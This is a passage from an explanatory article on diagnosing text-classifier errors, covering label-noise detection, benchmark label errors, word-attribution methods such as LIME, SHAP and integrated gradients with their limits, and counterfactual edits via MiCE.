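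The method uses these counts to estimate label noise, the share of labels that are wrong. Suppose 500 reviews are labelled negative and 500 positive. Of those labelled negative, 380 pass the threshold for negative and 20 pass the one for positive. The method scales these 400 up to 500, which gives an estimated 475 correct labels and 25 wrong ones. If the same calculation finds 10 wrong labels among the positives, the estimated noise is 35 in 1,000, or 3.5%. The method can then rank the reviews by how far the probability of the given label falls below that of the best alternative, and people can check the top 35.

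Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this procedure finds all the wrong labels and flags no correct ones. One condition is that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, not on the text. This assumption is doubtful for sentiment labels, because an annotator is more likely to mislabel a complaint phrased as praise than a blunt one.

A more basic problem is that the method does not separate wrong labels from confident model errors, because the model confidently disagrees with the label in both cases. If the model regularly misclassifies sarcastic reviews with high confidence, the method will flag them even when their labels are correct.

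People therefore have to check the results. In a later study, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied confident learning to ten well-known datasets, three of them text. They showed flagged items to five crowd workers each and counted a label as an error if fewer than three supported it.

| Dataset | Flagged items checked | Label not upheld | Majority for the model's label instead |
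|---|---|---|---|
| 20news (discussion posts by topic) | 93 | 82 | 22 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 173 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 1,000 | 732 | 302 |

On IMDB, the workers agreed with the original label for 585 of the 1,310 flagged reviews. The estimated error rates for the three text datasets ranged from 1.1% to 3.9%, but these are minimums because nobody checked the unflagged items. When experts examined a sample of unflagged pictures from ImageNet, an image dataset, they found problems with 16% of the labels.

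Wrong labels can also hide model errors. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 image classifiers on ImageNet pictures whose labels people had corrected. The classifier that ranked first on the original labels came 29th on the corrected ones, which suggests that it had learned to reproduce the annotators' mistakes. An analysis that looks only at mismatches with the gold label would miss these errors.

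In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) look for bad labels during training. After each epoch, or pass through the training data, they record the probability the model gives the gold label. The average of these probabilities is the text's confidence, and their standard deviation is its variability. A map of the dataset plots every text by these two numbers. A text with probabilities of 0.10, 0.05, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.10 has a confidence of 0.08 and a variability of 0.02. It counts as "hard to learn" because the probability stays low throughout training. If the probabilities are 0.2, 0.8, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.3, confidence is 0.52 and variability is 0.28, and the text counts as "ambiguous".

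Mislabelled texts tend to collect in the hard-to-learn region. When the researchers reversed 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences, and retrained the model, the altered examples moved towards low confidence. They then trained a simple detector on confidence alone and applied it to SNLI, a dataset for classifying whether one sentence follows from another. Two of the researchers relabelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged examples without seeing the original labels, and found that 76% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the others.

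Dataset maps take little more computation than an ordinary training run, but they require a record of each training epoch, so a developer who only prompts an LLM can't make them. Confident learning needs only probabilities. The maps also describe only texts that the model trained on, so to check the labels of misclassified test texts, a developer would have to add those texts to the training data of a separate run.

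### How many apparent errors come from the benchmark

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples from 15 popular benchmarks to find out how many apparent model errors are really benchmark errors. They gave each question to several LLMs and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong reference answers, discarded questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, and called the results "platinum" benchmarks.

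The share of apparent model errors caused by faults in the benchmark ranged from 0% to 93%, and was above half for eight of the 14 benchmarks with a reported figure. TabFact, in which a model decides whether a table supports a statement, was the closest to text classification. Of 200 TabFact questions, 27 were badly written and three had the wrong answer, and together these accounted for 75% of the models' errors. The share was 10% for the Winograd test, in which a model decides what a pronoun refers to. It was 0% for two sets of logic puzzles, probably because a program had generated the questions and answers.

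Arithmetic explains part of this variation. Suppose 3% of the labels in a test set are wrong. A classifier that is 80% accurate disagrees with the gold label on 20% of texts, so bad labels can explain at most 15% of its apparent errors. For a classifier that is 96% accurate, they could explain up to 75%. The same dataset therefore needs closer checking as classifiers improve.

The cleaning method tends to favour the models. It catches a wrong label only if at least one model disagrees with it, so it misses mistakes that every model shares with the annotator. Almost every model still failed some questions on almost every cleaned benchmark, including simple ones. The models date from January 2025 or earlier. Current ones would probably make fewer genuine errors, so a larger share of the apparent errors would come from faults in the benchmark.

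Recent studies have found similar problems elsewhere. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports annotation errors in about 42% of the items in each of two datasets for translating English into formal logic. Correcting these errors raised the accuracy of leading LLMs by 11 to 23 percentage points. *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (2026) covers a task closer to classification, in which an LLM tags biomedical passages with the concepts they mention. In a small sample, 17.3% of the tags that had been counted as false were supported by the passage but missing from the gold labels.

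*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) used a statistical technique from educational testing to flag suspicious benchmark items. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. Some of the bad labels came from mechanical labelling rules, and others were copied unchanged from older datasets. A developer who finds a wrong label may therefore find the same mistake in other benchmarks.

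### When no single label is right

Some of the items Land flagged had no single defensible answer, so calling their labels wrong is misleading.

Such texts make up a large part of what studies report as label errors. The crowd workers did not uphold the labels of 725 of IMDB's 25,000 test reviews, which gives the dataset its reported error rate of 2.9%. For 552 of those reviews, no alternative label won a majority. Only the other 173, or 0.7% of the test set, had a wrong label and a clear replacement.

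De Andrade and colleagues give an example of an ambivalent product review: "Expensive but won't oxidize metal. Maybe better than soap". One reader may think the price outweighs the rest, and another that the product works and is worth buying. Both have understood the review, but they disagree because the task allows only one label for two opinions. Labelling price and quality separately would remove much of the disagreement.

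Dataset maps cannot reliably separate disputed texts from mislabelled ones. Using five human labels for each SNLI development example, Swayamdipta and colleagues found that annotators often disagreed on examples where the model had low confidence. Mislabelled examples also tend to have low confidence. Once confidence was known, variability added little information about human agreement. The "ambiguous" region therefore contains texts that are ambiguous to the model, but people may find them clear.

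A better test is to show the text to several new readers without any label. If nearly all choose the same label and it differs from the gold label, the gold label is probably wrong. If they split, the text may have no single correct label. Asking one expert takes less work but can't show whether readers disagree.

How to handle disputed texts depends on the purpose of the analysis. Vendrow and colleagues discarded them, which makes sense for measuring whether a model is reliable on clear questions. But a company that sorts customer reviews will keep receiving mixed ones, and its developers need to know how the classifier handles them. They could keep all the annotators' labels and compare the split with the model's probabilities. If three of five annotators call a review positive and the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.45, the prediction is wrong by the majority label, but the probability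 is fairly close to the annotators' 0.6. A probability of 0.02 would be much further off, yet both predictions count as one error when accuracy is calculated.

### What a category such as "sarcasm" explains

Even when the label is right and the model is wrong, a category of error describes only the text.

Koupaee and Wang (2018), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks in NLP*, analysed the errors of a small neural network that classified film reviews and attributed about 40% of them to metaphors. One of their examples is "If Melville is creatively a great whale, this film is canned tuna." Barnes and colleagues use the same sentence as an example of sarcasm or irony. Both descriptions are reasonable, but neither shows how a classifier came to mislabel the sentence. The design of Koupaee and Wang's network is a better clue, because the network processed each word separately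 and so could not connect the tuna with the whale.

In another of their examples, the researchers did find a cause in the model. The network classified "A very average science fiction film" as positive. By examining the network's internal values, they traced this mainly to the word "science", which the network represented much like words found in positive reviews. A reader would be unlikely to guess this, since "science" expresses no opinion.

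A category can still suggest a cause if analysts also check how common it is among texts the model classified correctly. Suppose a quarter of the misclassified film reviews are sarcastic. If a quarter of the correctly classified ones are too, sarcasm does not make an error more likely. De Andrade and colleagues examined only errors, so we cannot tell from their figures whether their categories are just as common among correctly classified texts.

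Barnes and colleagues did make such a comparison for negation, and it showed a pattern that the count of 97 errors involving negation could not. The average distance between "not" and the word it modified was similar in the two groups, at 2.7 words in misclassified sentences and 2.5 in correctly classified ones. But the negation was irrelevant to the opinion in 80% of the correctly classified sentences and only 25% of the misclassified ones. This suggests that the classifiers had learned to ignore most negation, which works only when the negation doesn't affect the opinion.

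To help BERT learn how words combine, Barnes and colleagues retrained it on film reviews in which annotators had labelled individual phrases as well as whole sentences. On their set of hard sentences, accuracy rose from 23.9% to 38.6% for those with negation but fell from 20.8% to 18.8% for ironic ones. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, because many of the sentences had been chosen because the original BERT misclassified them. The ironic sentences were chosen in the same way, but accuracy on them did not improve. The negation errors therefore seem to have come partly from a lack of suitable training data. The errors on ironic sentences probably had some other cause, although the set contained few such sentences.

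De Andrade and colleagues propose running a sarcasm detector first and passing its result to the sentiment classifier, but they have not tested this. If it corrected most of the errors on sarcastic texts and few of the others, that would be good evidence that failing to recognise sarcasm had caused the errors on sarcastic texts.

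## Which words pushed the prediction the wrong way

*When and Why does a Model Fail?* (Liu, Guo and Mahmud, 2021) describes a sentiment classifier that labelled the sentence "Panera gives me diarrhea" positive. The sentence contains no sarcasm, negation or mixed opinion, so the usual error categories do little to explain the mistake. The researchers instead computed an attribution for each word, a number that measures its contribution to the prediction. The classifier had learned to treat "Panera", the name of an American restaurant chain, as praise. The name contributed 0.576 towards "positive" and "gives" another 0.046, while "diarrhea" counted against it by only 0.159.

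### Four ways to score words

The most direct method deletes one word at a time and runs the classifier again. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, define a word's importance as the resulting fall in the probability of the predicted label, y:

importance of word i = P(y | text) − P(y | text without word i)

In the constructed example, "Slow start, but a superb ending", the classifier wrongly predicts "negative" with a probability of 0.69. Deleting "slow" raises the logit for "positive" from −0.8 to +1.2 and lowers the probability of "negative" to 0.23, so the importance of "slow" is 0.46. Deleting "superb" raises the probability of "negative" to 0.88, so the importance of "superb" is −0.19. If we measure changes in the logit instead, the contributions are −2.0 for "slow" and +1.2 for "superb", the same as their weights.

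Deletion can miss words that duplicate each other. Suppose another classifier gives a logit of −2 to any review containing "dull", "boring" or both, and 0 to all others. In the review "dull and boring", deleting either word leaves the logit at −2 because the other word remains. Deletion therefore assigns 0 to both words, although together they produced the whole logit.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, removes several words at once. It works in four steps:

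1. Make many copies of the text, each with a random set of words removed.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record its output.
3. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the words that remain.

The fit chooses the coefficients w that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ over copies c: weight(c) × [f(c) − (w₀ + w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ)]²

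Here f(c) is the classifier's output on the copy, and cᵢ is 1 if the copy contains word i and 0 otherwise. The coefficient wᵢ is the attribution of word i. The logit of the constructed classifier is a weighted sum, so LIME recovers −2.0 and +1.2. For a neural network, the linear model is only an approximation, and a different random set of copies can give different attributions.

LIME can also help users anticipate errors. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 92.4% accuracy. The words that moved its predictions showed that it relied on a quirk of the dataset, so it would have failed on texts from other sources.

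SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, is based on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It builds the text from nothing by adding words one at a time, in every possible order. A word's attribution is the average change in the output when that word arrives:

φᵢ = Σ over S: [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

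S stands for each set of words that leaves out word i, |S| is the number of words in it, and v(S) is the output when only those words are present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. In "dull and boring", whichever adjective is added first changes the logit by −2 and the other changes nothing, so each gets −1. The exact calculation needs the output for every subset of words. There are 64 subsets for the six-word review in the constructed example and over a million for a 20-word sentence, so software works from a sample.

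Integrated gradients, the method that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, doesn't remove words outright. A neural network represents each word as a vector, so the method can move gradually from a neutral input, called the baseline, to the real text:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here bᵢ is the baseline value of the input number xᵢ, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real text. Software computes the gradient at evenly spaced points between the two, averages the results and multiplies by xᵢ − bᵢ. It then adds up the values for all the numbers in a word's vector. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5% of the exact integral. Averaging matters because small changes to the input barely alter a predicted probability that is already close to 0 or 1, so the gradient at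 the real text can be close to zero even for the words that produced the prediction.

SHAP and integrated gradients both satisfy completeness, meaning that their attributions add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline. In the constructed example, the attributions −2.0 and 1.2 add up to −0.8, which is the logit of the review (−0.8) minus the logit of an empty text (0).

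### The choice of baseline

Each method has to put something in the place of a missing word.

| Method | What replaces a missing word | Computation for n words |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing, or a token that stands for a hidden word | n + 1 runs |
| LIME | Nothing, or a token for a hidden or unknown word | Often 1,000 runs or more |
| SHAP | A token for a hidden word, or words from other texts | 2ⁿ runs if exact, fewer with sampling |
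| Integrated gradients | A vector, such as all zeros or the vector of a hidden word | One gradient per step |

The attributions depend on the choice of baseline. With an empty text as the baseline, "slow" gets −2.0. If the baseline instead replaces "slow" with "gentle", which has a weight of −0.4, "slow" gets −1.6. Both values are correct, but the first is relative to no word and the second to a milder criticism.

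A black image is a common baseline for pictures, but text has no obvious equivalent. An empty text may not be neutral. A classifier trained mostly on positive reviews may well label it positive, and this bias could cause the classifier to label a borderline complaint positive too. The attributions leave the bias out because it is already present in the baseline, so a developer should check the prediction for the baseline as well as the scores for the words.

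### Why this label and not the right one

With three or more classes, a word can raise the predicted class and the correct class equally. Contrastive attribution removes this shared support by explaining the difference between two logits. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, use it to analyse the failures of LLMs. For a classifier, the quantity to explain is:

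Δ = logit of the predicted class − logit of the gold class

Suppose that a news classifier files the headline "Record profit for striker's club" under sport, while the gold label is business. Suppose also that its logits are simple sums of word contributions:

| Word | Sport | Business | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| profit | 0 | 1.4 | −1.4 |
| for | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| striker's | 1.6 | 0 | +1.6 |
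| club | 0.9 | 0.3 | +0.6 |
| Total | 4.0 | 3.2 | +0.8 |

An ordinary attribution for "sport" ranks "record" second, at 1.5, but the word supports both classes equally, so it doesn't explain the error. The contrast also shows the importance of "profit", which has no effect on the sport logit but is the main evidence for the right answer. "Striker's" and "club" together outweigh "profit".

Li and colleagues' tool, DeepNLPVis, makes a similar comparison. The user picks two classes, p and q, and the tool replaces their scores with s_p / (s_p + s_q), which removes the influence of all other classes. In a classifier with two classes and a single logit, such as the constructed one, ordinary attribution is already contrastive because evidence for one class is evidence against the other.

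The method needs a correct gold label. If the annotator mislabeled the example, the contrast will show why the model didn't make the same mistake.

### Words the model used and words it ignored

In the constructed example, all four methods give "but" an attribution of 0 when the baseline is an empty text. This is accurate because the classifier ignores "but", yet ignoring it is arguably why the classifier fails.

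Attribution divides a score among the inputs that produced it, so it shows what the model used but not what it failed to use. The scores do not distinguish "but" from "start", "a" and "ending", which also get 0. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* acknowledges a related limit of integrated gradients, which do not address the interactions between inputs or the logic of the network.

Researchers can notice a neglected word only if they already have an idea of which words should count. Tan and colleagues got this idea partly from a larger model. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small LLM, for a travel itinerary without commas, and it soon wrote a comma. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against this choice but didn't. In Qwen3-4B, a larger model from the same family, it clearly did. The comparison revealed the neglect only because a better model was available and the researchers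 knew which word to look at.

Attribution works better for errors such as the one about Panera, where the model relied on a word that it should have ignored. Liu and colleagues used such words to find further errors without gold labels. They measured the average effect of deleting each word from the training texts, then asked crowd workers to check the 2,000 most influential words. The workers found 161 that the classifier had learned wrongly, including "netflix" as negative and "popeyes" as positive. For a new text, the researchers divided the contribution of these suspect words by the total contribution of all words supporting the prediction. For the Panera complaint, this gives:

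0.576 / (0.576 + 0.046) ≈ 0.93

The sentence "Panera is good" scores only 0.50, because "good" provides half of the support for what is in fact the right label.

On a public set of tweets, 85.9% of the predictions that the word-based method scored above 0.4 were wrong. The classifier was only 46.3% accurate, so flagging tweets at random would already have been right about 54% of the time. Flagging the predictions in which the model was least confident is a harder baseline to beat. Among the top 100 flagged tweets, 82% were errors with the word-based method and 71% with the confidence-based one. Among the top 400, the difference almost disappeared. The word-based method was most useful for finding confident mistakes. About 40% of the errors it found above the 0.4 threshold had a predicted probability of more than 0.7.

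### Testing attributions by deleting words

Two common tests check whether the words with the highest attributions really drive the prediction. They come from *ERASER* (2019), a collection of datasets for evaluating explanations of language models. If y is the predicted label, the tests compute:

comprehensiveness = P(y | text) − P(y | text without the top words)

sufficiency = P(y | text) − P(y | top words alone)

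A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing the important words should weaken the prediction, and low sufficiency, because those words alone should support it. Neither formula uses the gold label, so both also work for wrong predictions.

In the constructed example, an explanation that selects "slow" has a comprehensiveness of 0.69 − 0.23 = 0.46. Its sufficiency is 0.69 − 0.88 = −0.19, which is negative because "slow" alone makes the classifier more confident than the whole review does. The false explanation that selects "but" does worse on both tests, with a comprehensiveness of 0 and a sufficiency of 0.19.

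These results are reliable because the constructed classifier treats words independently. Neural networks do not, and as Sun noted, a text with words missing may be unlike anything in their training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) states formally that a test that hides words is valid only if the model was trained on texts with hidden words, a condition that an ordinary fine-tuned classifier may not meet.

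One remedy is to remove the supposedly important words from the training data and retrain the model. The shortened texts are then no longer unfamiliar, but the new model is not the one that made the error.

Deletion tests also favour methods that work by deletion, since the method and the test measure nearly the same thing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that some evaluations check whether the attributions add up to the change in the model's output. This check can be even less informative than a deletion test, because SHAP and integrated gradients pass it by design, no matter how they divide the total among the words.

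### Texts reduced to nonsense

Feng and colleagues repeatedly removed the word that attribution scored as least important, stopping before the prediction changed. If the scores measured importance, as people assume, the short text that remained should have contained the essential words.

The models performed three tasks: answering questions about a passage (SQuAD), answering questions about a picture, and deciding how two sentences are related (SNLI). On average, only 1.5 to 2.3 words remained. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", the model gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Results were similar for sentiment analysis.

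People could make little sense of these fragments. On SQuAD, crowd workers' F1 score fell from 81 with the full questions to 32 with the reduced ones. On picture questions, their accuracy fell from 76% to 41%. When workers had to choose between a reduced text and one of the same length with words removed at random, they split almost evenly.

The scores were also unstable. In one question about a contest for free advertising, removing a single unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. A developer who relies on one set of scores might therefore blame a word that would look harmless in a nearly identical text.

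Feng and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the models' overconfidence on meaningless input. In one example, the model could still answer a question about where the Broncos practised after the word "Broncos" was deleted, so the low score that deletion gave the word was correct.

To test this diagnosis, they trained the models further to be uncertain about the reduced texts. Accuracy on normal texts barely changed, but the reduced SQuAD questions grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words and human performance on them rose from 32 to 52. Training on randomly shortened texts did not have this effect. Overconfidence was therefore a large part of the problem. However, developers usually need to explain an error made by the model they already have, and a strange explanation may be accurate because the model itself behaves strangely.

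### Finding planted shortcuts

A fairer test needs a model whose important words are known in advance. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) created such models in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by planting a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label but is not part of the task. To two sentiment datasets and one of toxic comments, they added texts containing invented tokens that determined the label. In the simplest version, a single token was enough. In the others, a token counted only if a second one was present, or the order of two tokens decided the label.

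The classifiers learned these rules almost perfectly, with at least 99.7% accuracy on test texts whose labels depended on the planted tokens. Classifiers trained without the planted tokens scored 50% on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts could have revealed the label. A faithful method should therefore rank the planted tokens highest.

The table shows what share of the top-ranked tokens were planted, with the lowest and highest results from nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. An LSTM is an older kind of neural network that reads a text word by word.

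| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient (L2 norm) | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies, unknown-word token | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, hidden- or unknown-word baseline | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.67–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.14–0.79 | 0.67–1.00 |

The simplest method, which measures the length of the gradient for each word's vector, was the best for BERT and among the worst for the LSTM. For BERT, the results of integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline, but raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference. Methods that did well on single tokens did not always do well on pairs.

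In one variation, the researchers built test texts in which the planted tokens indicated the opposite of the original label, such as a positive review with tokens for "negative". The classifier followed the tokens and got the original label wrong, as a classifier misled by a real shortcut would. The attribution methods performed much as before, which suggests that a method that can find a simple shortcut behind a correct prediction can also find one behind a wrong prediction.

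Real shortcuts are usually more complicated than the planted ones. Bastings and colleagues do mention sentiment classifiers that learned to rely on ratings in the review, such as "3 out of 10", which resemble the planted shortcuts. But a classifier might instead rely on a writing style or a topic spread over dozens of words, and the experiment does not cover such cases. The results also come from a single training run per model.

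Another drawback of a gradient's length is that it is never negative. It can show that "superb" and "slow" both matter, but not that they push the prediction in opposite directions. A developer could use it to find the important words, then delete each one to learn which pushed the prediction the wrong way. Other attribution methods may also be weak at identifying direction. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP and integrated gradients to features inside a model and found that their scores correlated moderately with the size of the features' effects, but hardly at all with the direction.

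### When the methods disagree

Developers who try several methods on the same error may get different answers. In one review that Bastings and colleagues examined, the token "eastwood" scored highest by gradient length, lowest by LIME and in between by integrated gradients.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how often explanation methods disagree. They trained an LSTM to sort news texts into four topics and explained its predictions with LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods. They then compared the methods in pairs, using the 11 words each method ranked as most important. For most pairs, fewer than 10% of those words had the same rank in both lists.

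Comparing ranks is a strict test, since swapping two words of nearly equal importance counts as two disagreements. The texts averaged about 44 words, so two random rankings would agree on the rank of about 2% of the words. If rank is ignored, two random lists of 11 words from the same text would share about 25% of their words, while the plain gradient and a closely related method shared 61%. This overlap is above chance, but too small for a developer to assume that another method would confirm a result.

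Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered disagreements between explanation methods. In a separate survey, 86% of responses showed that people either settled these disagreements with arbitrary rules, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

Two methods can give different scores and both be correct by their own definitions. In "dull and boring", deletion gives each adjective 0 because it measures the effect of removing one word while the other remains. SHAP gives each −1 because it divides their joint effect between them. On the logit of the constructed classifier, all four methods give the same scores if they use an empty text as baseline. The scores differ when words interact, which is also when an explanation is hardest to check by eye.

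*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about their predictions. This would make explanations somewhat less confusing for developers, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. The approach also doesn't help with classifiers already in use.

### What a theorem rules out

SHAP and integrated gradients both have mathematical guarantees. Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP values are the only solution within a certain class of methods that has a set of desirable properties. The original claim that integrated gradients were unique has counterexamples, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfy. None of these proofs shows that the properties help anyone understand an error.

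Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some feature attribution methods do not work for one important purpose. Their theorem covers any method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. If a model adds up separate effects, such a method gives each feature an attribution that depends only on that feature's own effect.

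Suppose two classifiers, A and B, use only the number of exclamation marks in a review, with zero marks as the baseline. As the number goes from zero to three, A's logit is 0, 1, 2 and 3, while B's is 0, 2, 4 and 3. For a review with three marks, completeness requires the marks' attribution to be 3 in both models. But removing one mark lowers A's logit and raises B's, so the attribution cannot show what a small change to the review would do.

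The theorem generalises this. For a sufficiently flexible class of models, any attribution value is compatible with any behaviour near the text. A user who tries to infer that behaviour from the attribution alone faces the limit:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Suppose the user wants to detect models whose logit rises with the feature. A rule guaranteed to catch 80% of them could also wrongly flag 80% or more of the others, and random guessing would do as well.

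Bilodeau and colleagues tested explanation methods on small neural networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets, but none of text. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but not on images.

The theorem concerns how the output responds when a feature takes nearby values, so it doesn't apply to a word that is simply present or absent. The numbers in the word's vector do have nearby values. The theorem also doesn't apply to models restricted to weighted sums, such as the constructed classifier. But its practical warning holds for words too. In "dull and boring", a SHAP value of −1 for "dull" wrongly suggests that deleting it would raise the logit.

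Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model to answer it. This can take many runs. In their example with ten numerical features, reliably detecting a small response takes about 20,000. Questions about a single error often need far fewer. To learn whether the classifier would still classify the review as negative without "slow", a developer can delete the word and run the classifier again.

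### Wrong answers from current language models

Most of this evidence comes from old models, and much of it does not separate correct predictions from wrong ones. Feng and colleagues showed crowd workers only texts the model had classified correctly, and Krishna and colleagues averaged over the whole test set.

*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) evaluates attributions separately for correct and incorrect answers, using models that answer questions from both images and text. It tests whether adding the highest-scoring parts of the input first restores the model's answer. The study's own method scored best for both. In one comparison it scored 0.466 for correct answers and 0.442 for incorrect ones, and the gap was smaller in two others. Some weaker methods scored slightly higher on incorrect answers. Attributions for errors were about as faithful as those for correct answers, at least by this test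 and for this kind of model.

Tan and colleagues studied only wrong outputs, which they collected from small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks covering instruction following, mathematics, programming and using software tools. For each failure, they looked for the earliest wrong token and an alternative that would have led to a correct output. They then explained the difference between the two tokens' logits with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts at the output and divides the difference among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the input.

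On three of the benchmarks, the scores for the input tokens showed a recognisable problem in most of the cases the researchers analysed. Most often, the model gave too little weight to a relevant token, such as "commas" in the itinerary request. Many of the mathematics errors remained unexplained, even after the researchers traced how the scores moved through the layers. For example, one model wrote a wrong digit when calculating a power, and no word in the question caused the error.

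These conclusions depend on how people read coloured text. Two annotators judged whether the scores explained each failure. Before discussing their criteria, they agreed on only 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Afterwards, they agreed on 88% of the programming cases. They did not examine correct answers in the same way, so it is unclear how often they would have found a "problem" where there was none.

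The researchers also hid the highest-scoring tokens one by one until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. Across 60 failures, they had to hide 1.7 tokens on average, compared with 3.7 when they chose tokens using a plain gradient, so the method finds influential tokens more efficiently. But they did not include randomly chosen tokens in the comparison, and the model may switch from one wrong answer to another.

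When larger models corrected a small model's errors, the scores shifted towards the right token, but they hardly changed for errors that persisted. Part of this shift was almost inevitable, because the scores roughly add up to the logit difference, which changes sign when an error is corrected. The more informative result is that the instruction tokens, which did not favour the right answer in the smallest model, clearly did in the larger ones.

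Tan and colleagues could analyse only 17% to 41% of the failures on each benchmark, mainly because they often found no single token that would have made the answer correct. Classification errors should be easier to analyse, because the labels are known in advance and the contrast is between the predicted label and the gold one. The method requires access to the model's internals, so developers working with a closed LLM must use methods that delete words instead.

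## Which changes to the text would correct the prediction

A counterfactual edit is a small change to a text that changes the classifier's prediction. It shows what the writer would have had to write for the classifier to get the text right, while an attribution measures only how much a word contributed to the error. Deleting a word to measure its attribution is the simplest kind of edit. Others replace words, add new ones or change their order.

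### The smallest edit that gives the gold label

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, define a counterfactual as the text closest to the original that gets a different label. For a misclassified text, the label we want is the gold one, so the search becomes:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = gold label

Here x is the original text, x′ is the edited text and f is the classifier. The distance d is often the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced. The edited text should also be fluent, because a classifier's response to gibberish is little evidence of how it handles normal writing.

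In the constructed example, "Slow start, but a superb ending", one replacement is enough. "Gentle" has a weight of −0.4, so putting it in place of "slow" gives:

z = −0.4 + 1.2 = +0.8

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)) ≈ 0.69

The prediction is now "positive", which is correct. But a different edit also works. The classifier counts words, so "Slow start, but a superb, superb ending" gives:

z = −2.0 + 1.2 + 1.2 = +0.4

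P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4)) ≈ 0.60

One edit replaces a word and the other adds a word, so they are the same size. The first suggests that the classifier gives "slow" too much weight, and the second that it gives "superb" too little. Both are accurate, because the error came from the balance between the two weights. An edit shows that a particular change is enough to correct the prediction, but not that the edited word was the only cause or that the other words had no effect.

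Replacing "slow" with any word weighted above −1.2, not just "gentle", would correct the prediction, and nearly every word the classifier knows has such a weight. "Purple start, but a superb ending" scores +1.2, higher than the version with "gentle", and is ruled out only because the edited text must be fluent.

Edits that leave the prediction unchanged can be just as informative. "Superb start, but a slow ending" contains the same words as the original in a different order, and its score is still −0.8, although most readers would find it a less favourable review. This shows that the classifier does not use word order, which could not be learned from the attributions.

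### Searching for an edit with MiCE

Nobody can try every possible edit to a text on a neural classifier. MiCE, introduced in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020), narrows the search by using a language model, called the editor, to fill gaps in the text.

MiCE first trains the editor. It uses gradients to rank the words in each training text by how much they influence the classifier, and masks the top 20% to 55%. The editor receives the label and the remaining words, and is trained to fill in the masked ones. It thereby learns which words go with which label.

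MiCE then edits the text that the developer wants to explain:

1. Mask some of the words, again choosing those with the largest gradients.
2. Put the desired label in front of the text and let the editor fill the gaps in 15 different ways.
3. Run the classifier on each version.
4. Try larger and smaller shares of masked words to find a small one that works.
5. If no version gets the desired label, keep the three most promising and start another round, up to a maximum of three.

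Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on three classifiers built from RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. They measured the flip rate, which is the share of texts for which MiCE found an edit that produced the desired label, and the edit size, which is the number of changed words divided by the length of the original. They measured fluency by comparing how well a language model could predict the words of the edited text and of the original, with 1.0 meaning equally well.

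| Task | Classifier's accuracy | Flip rate | Edit size | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 95.9% | 100% | 17.3% | 0.98 |
| Newsgroup posts, six topics | 85.3% | 99.2% | 26.1% | 0.97 |
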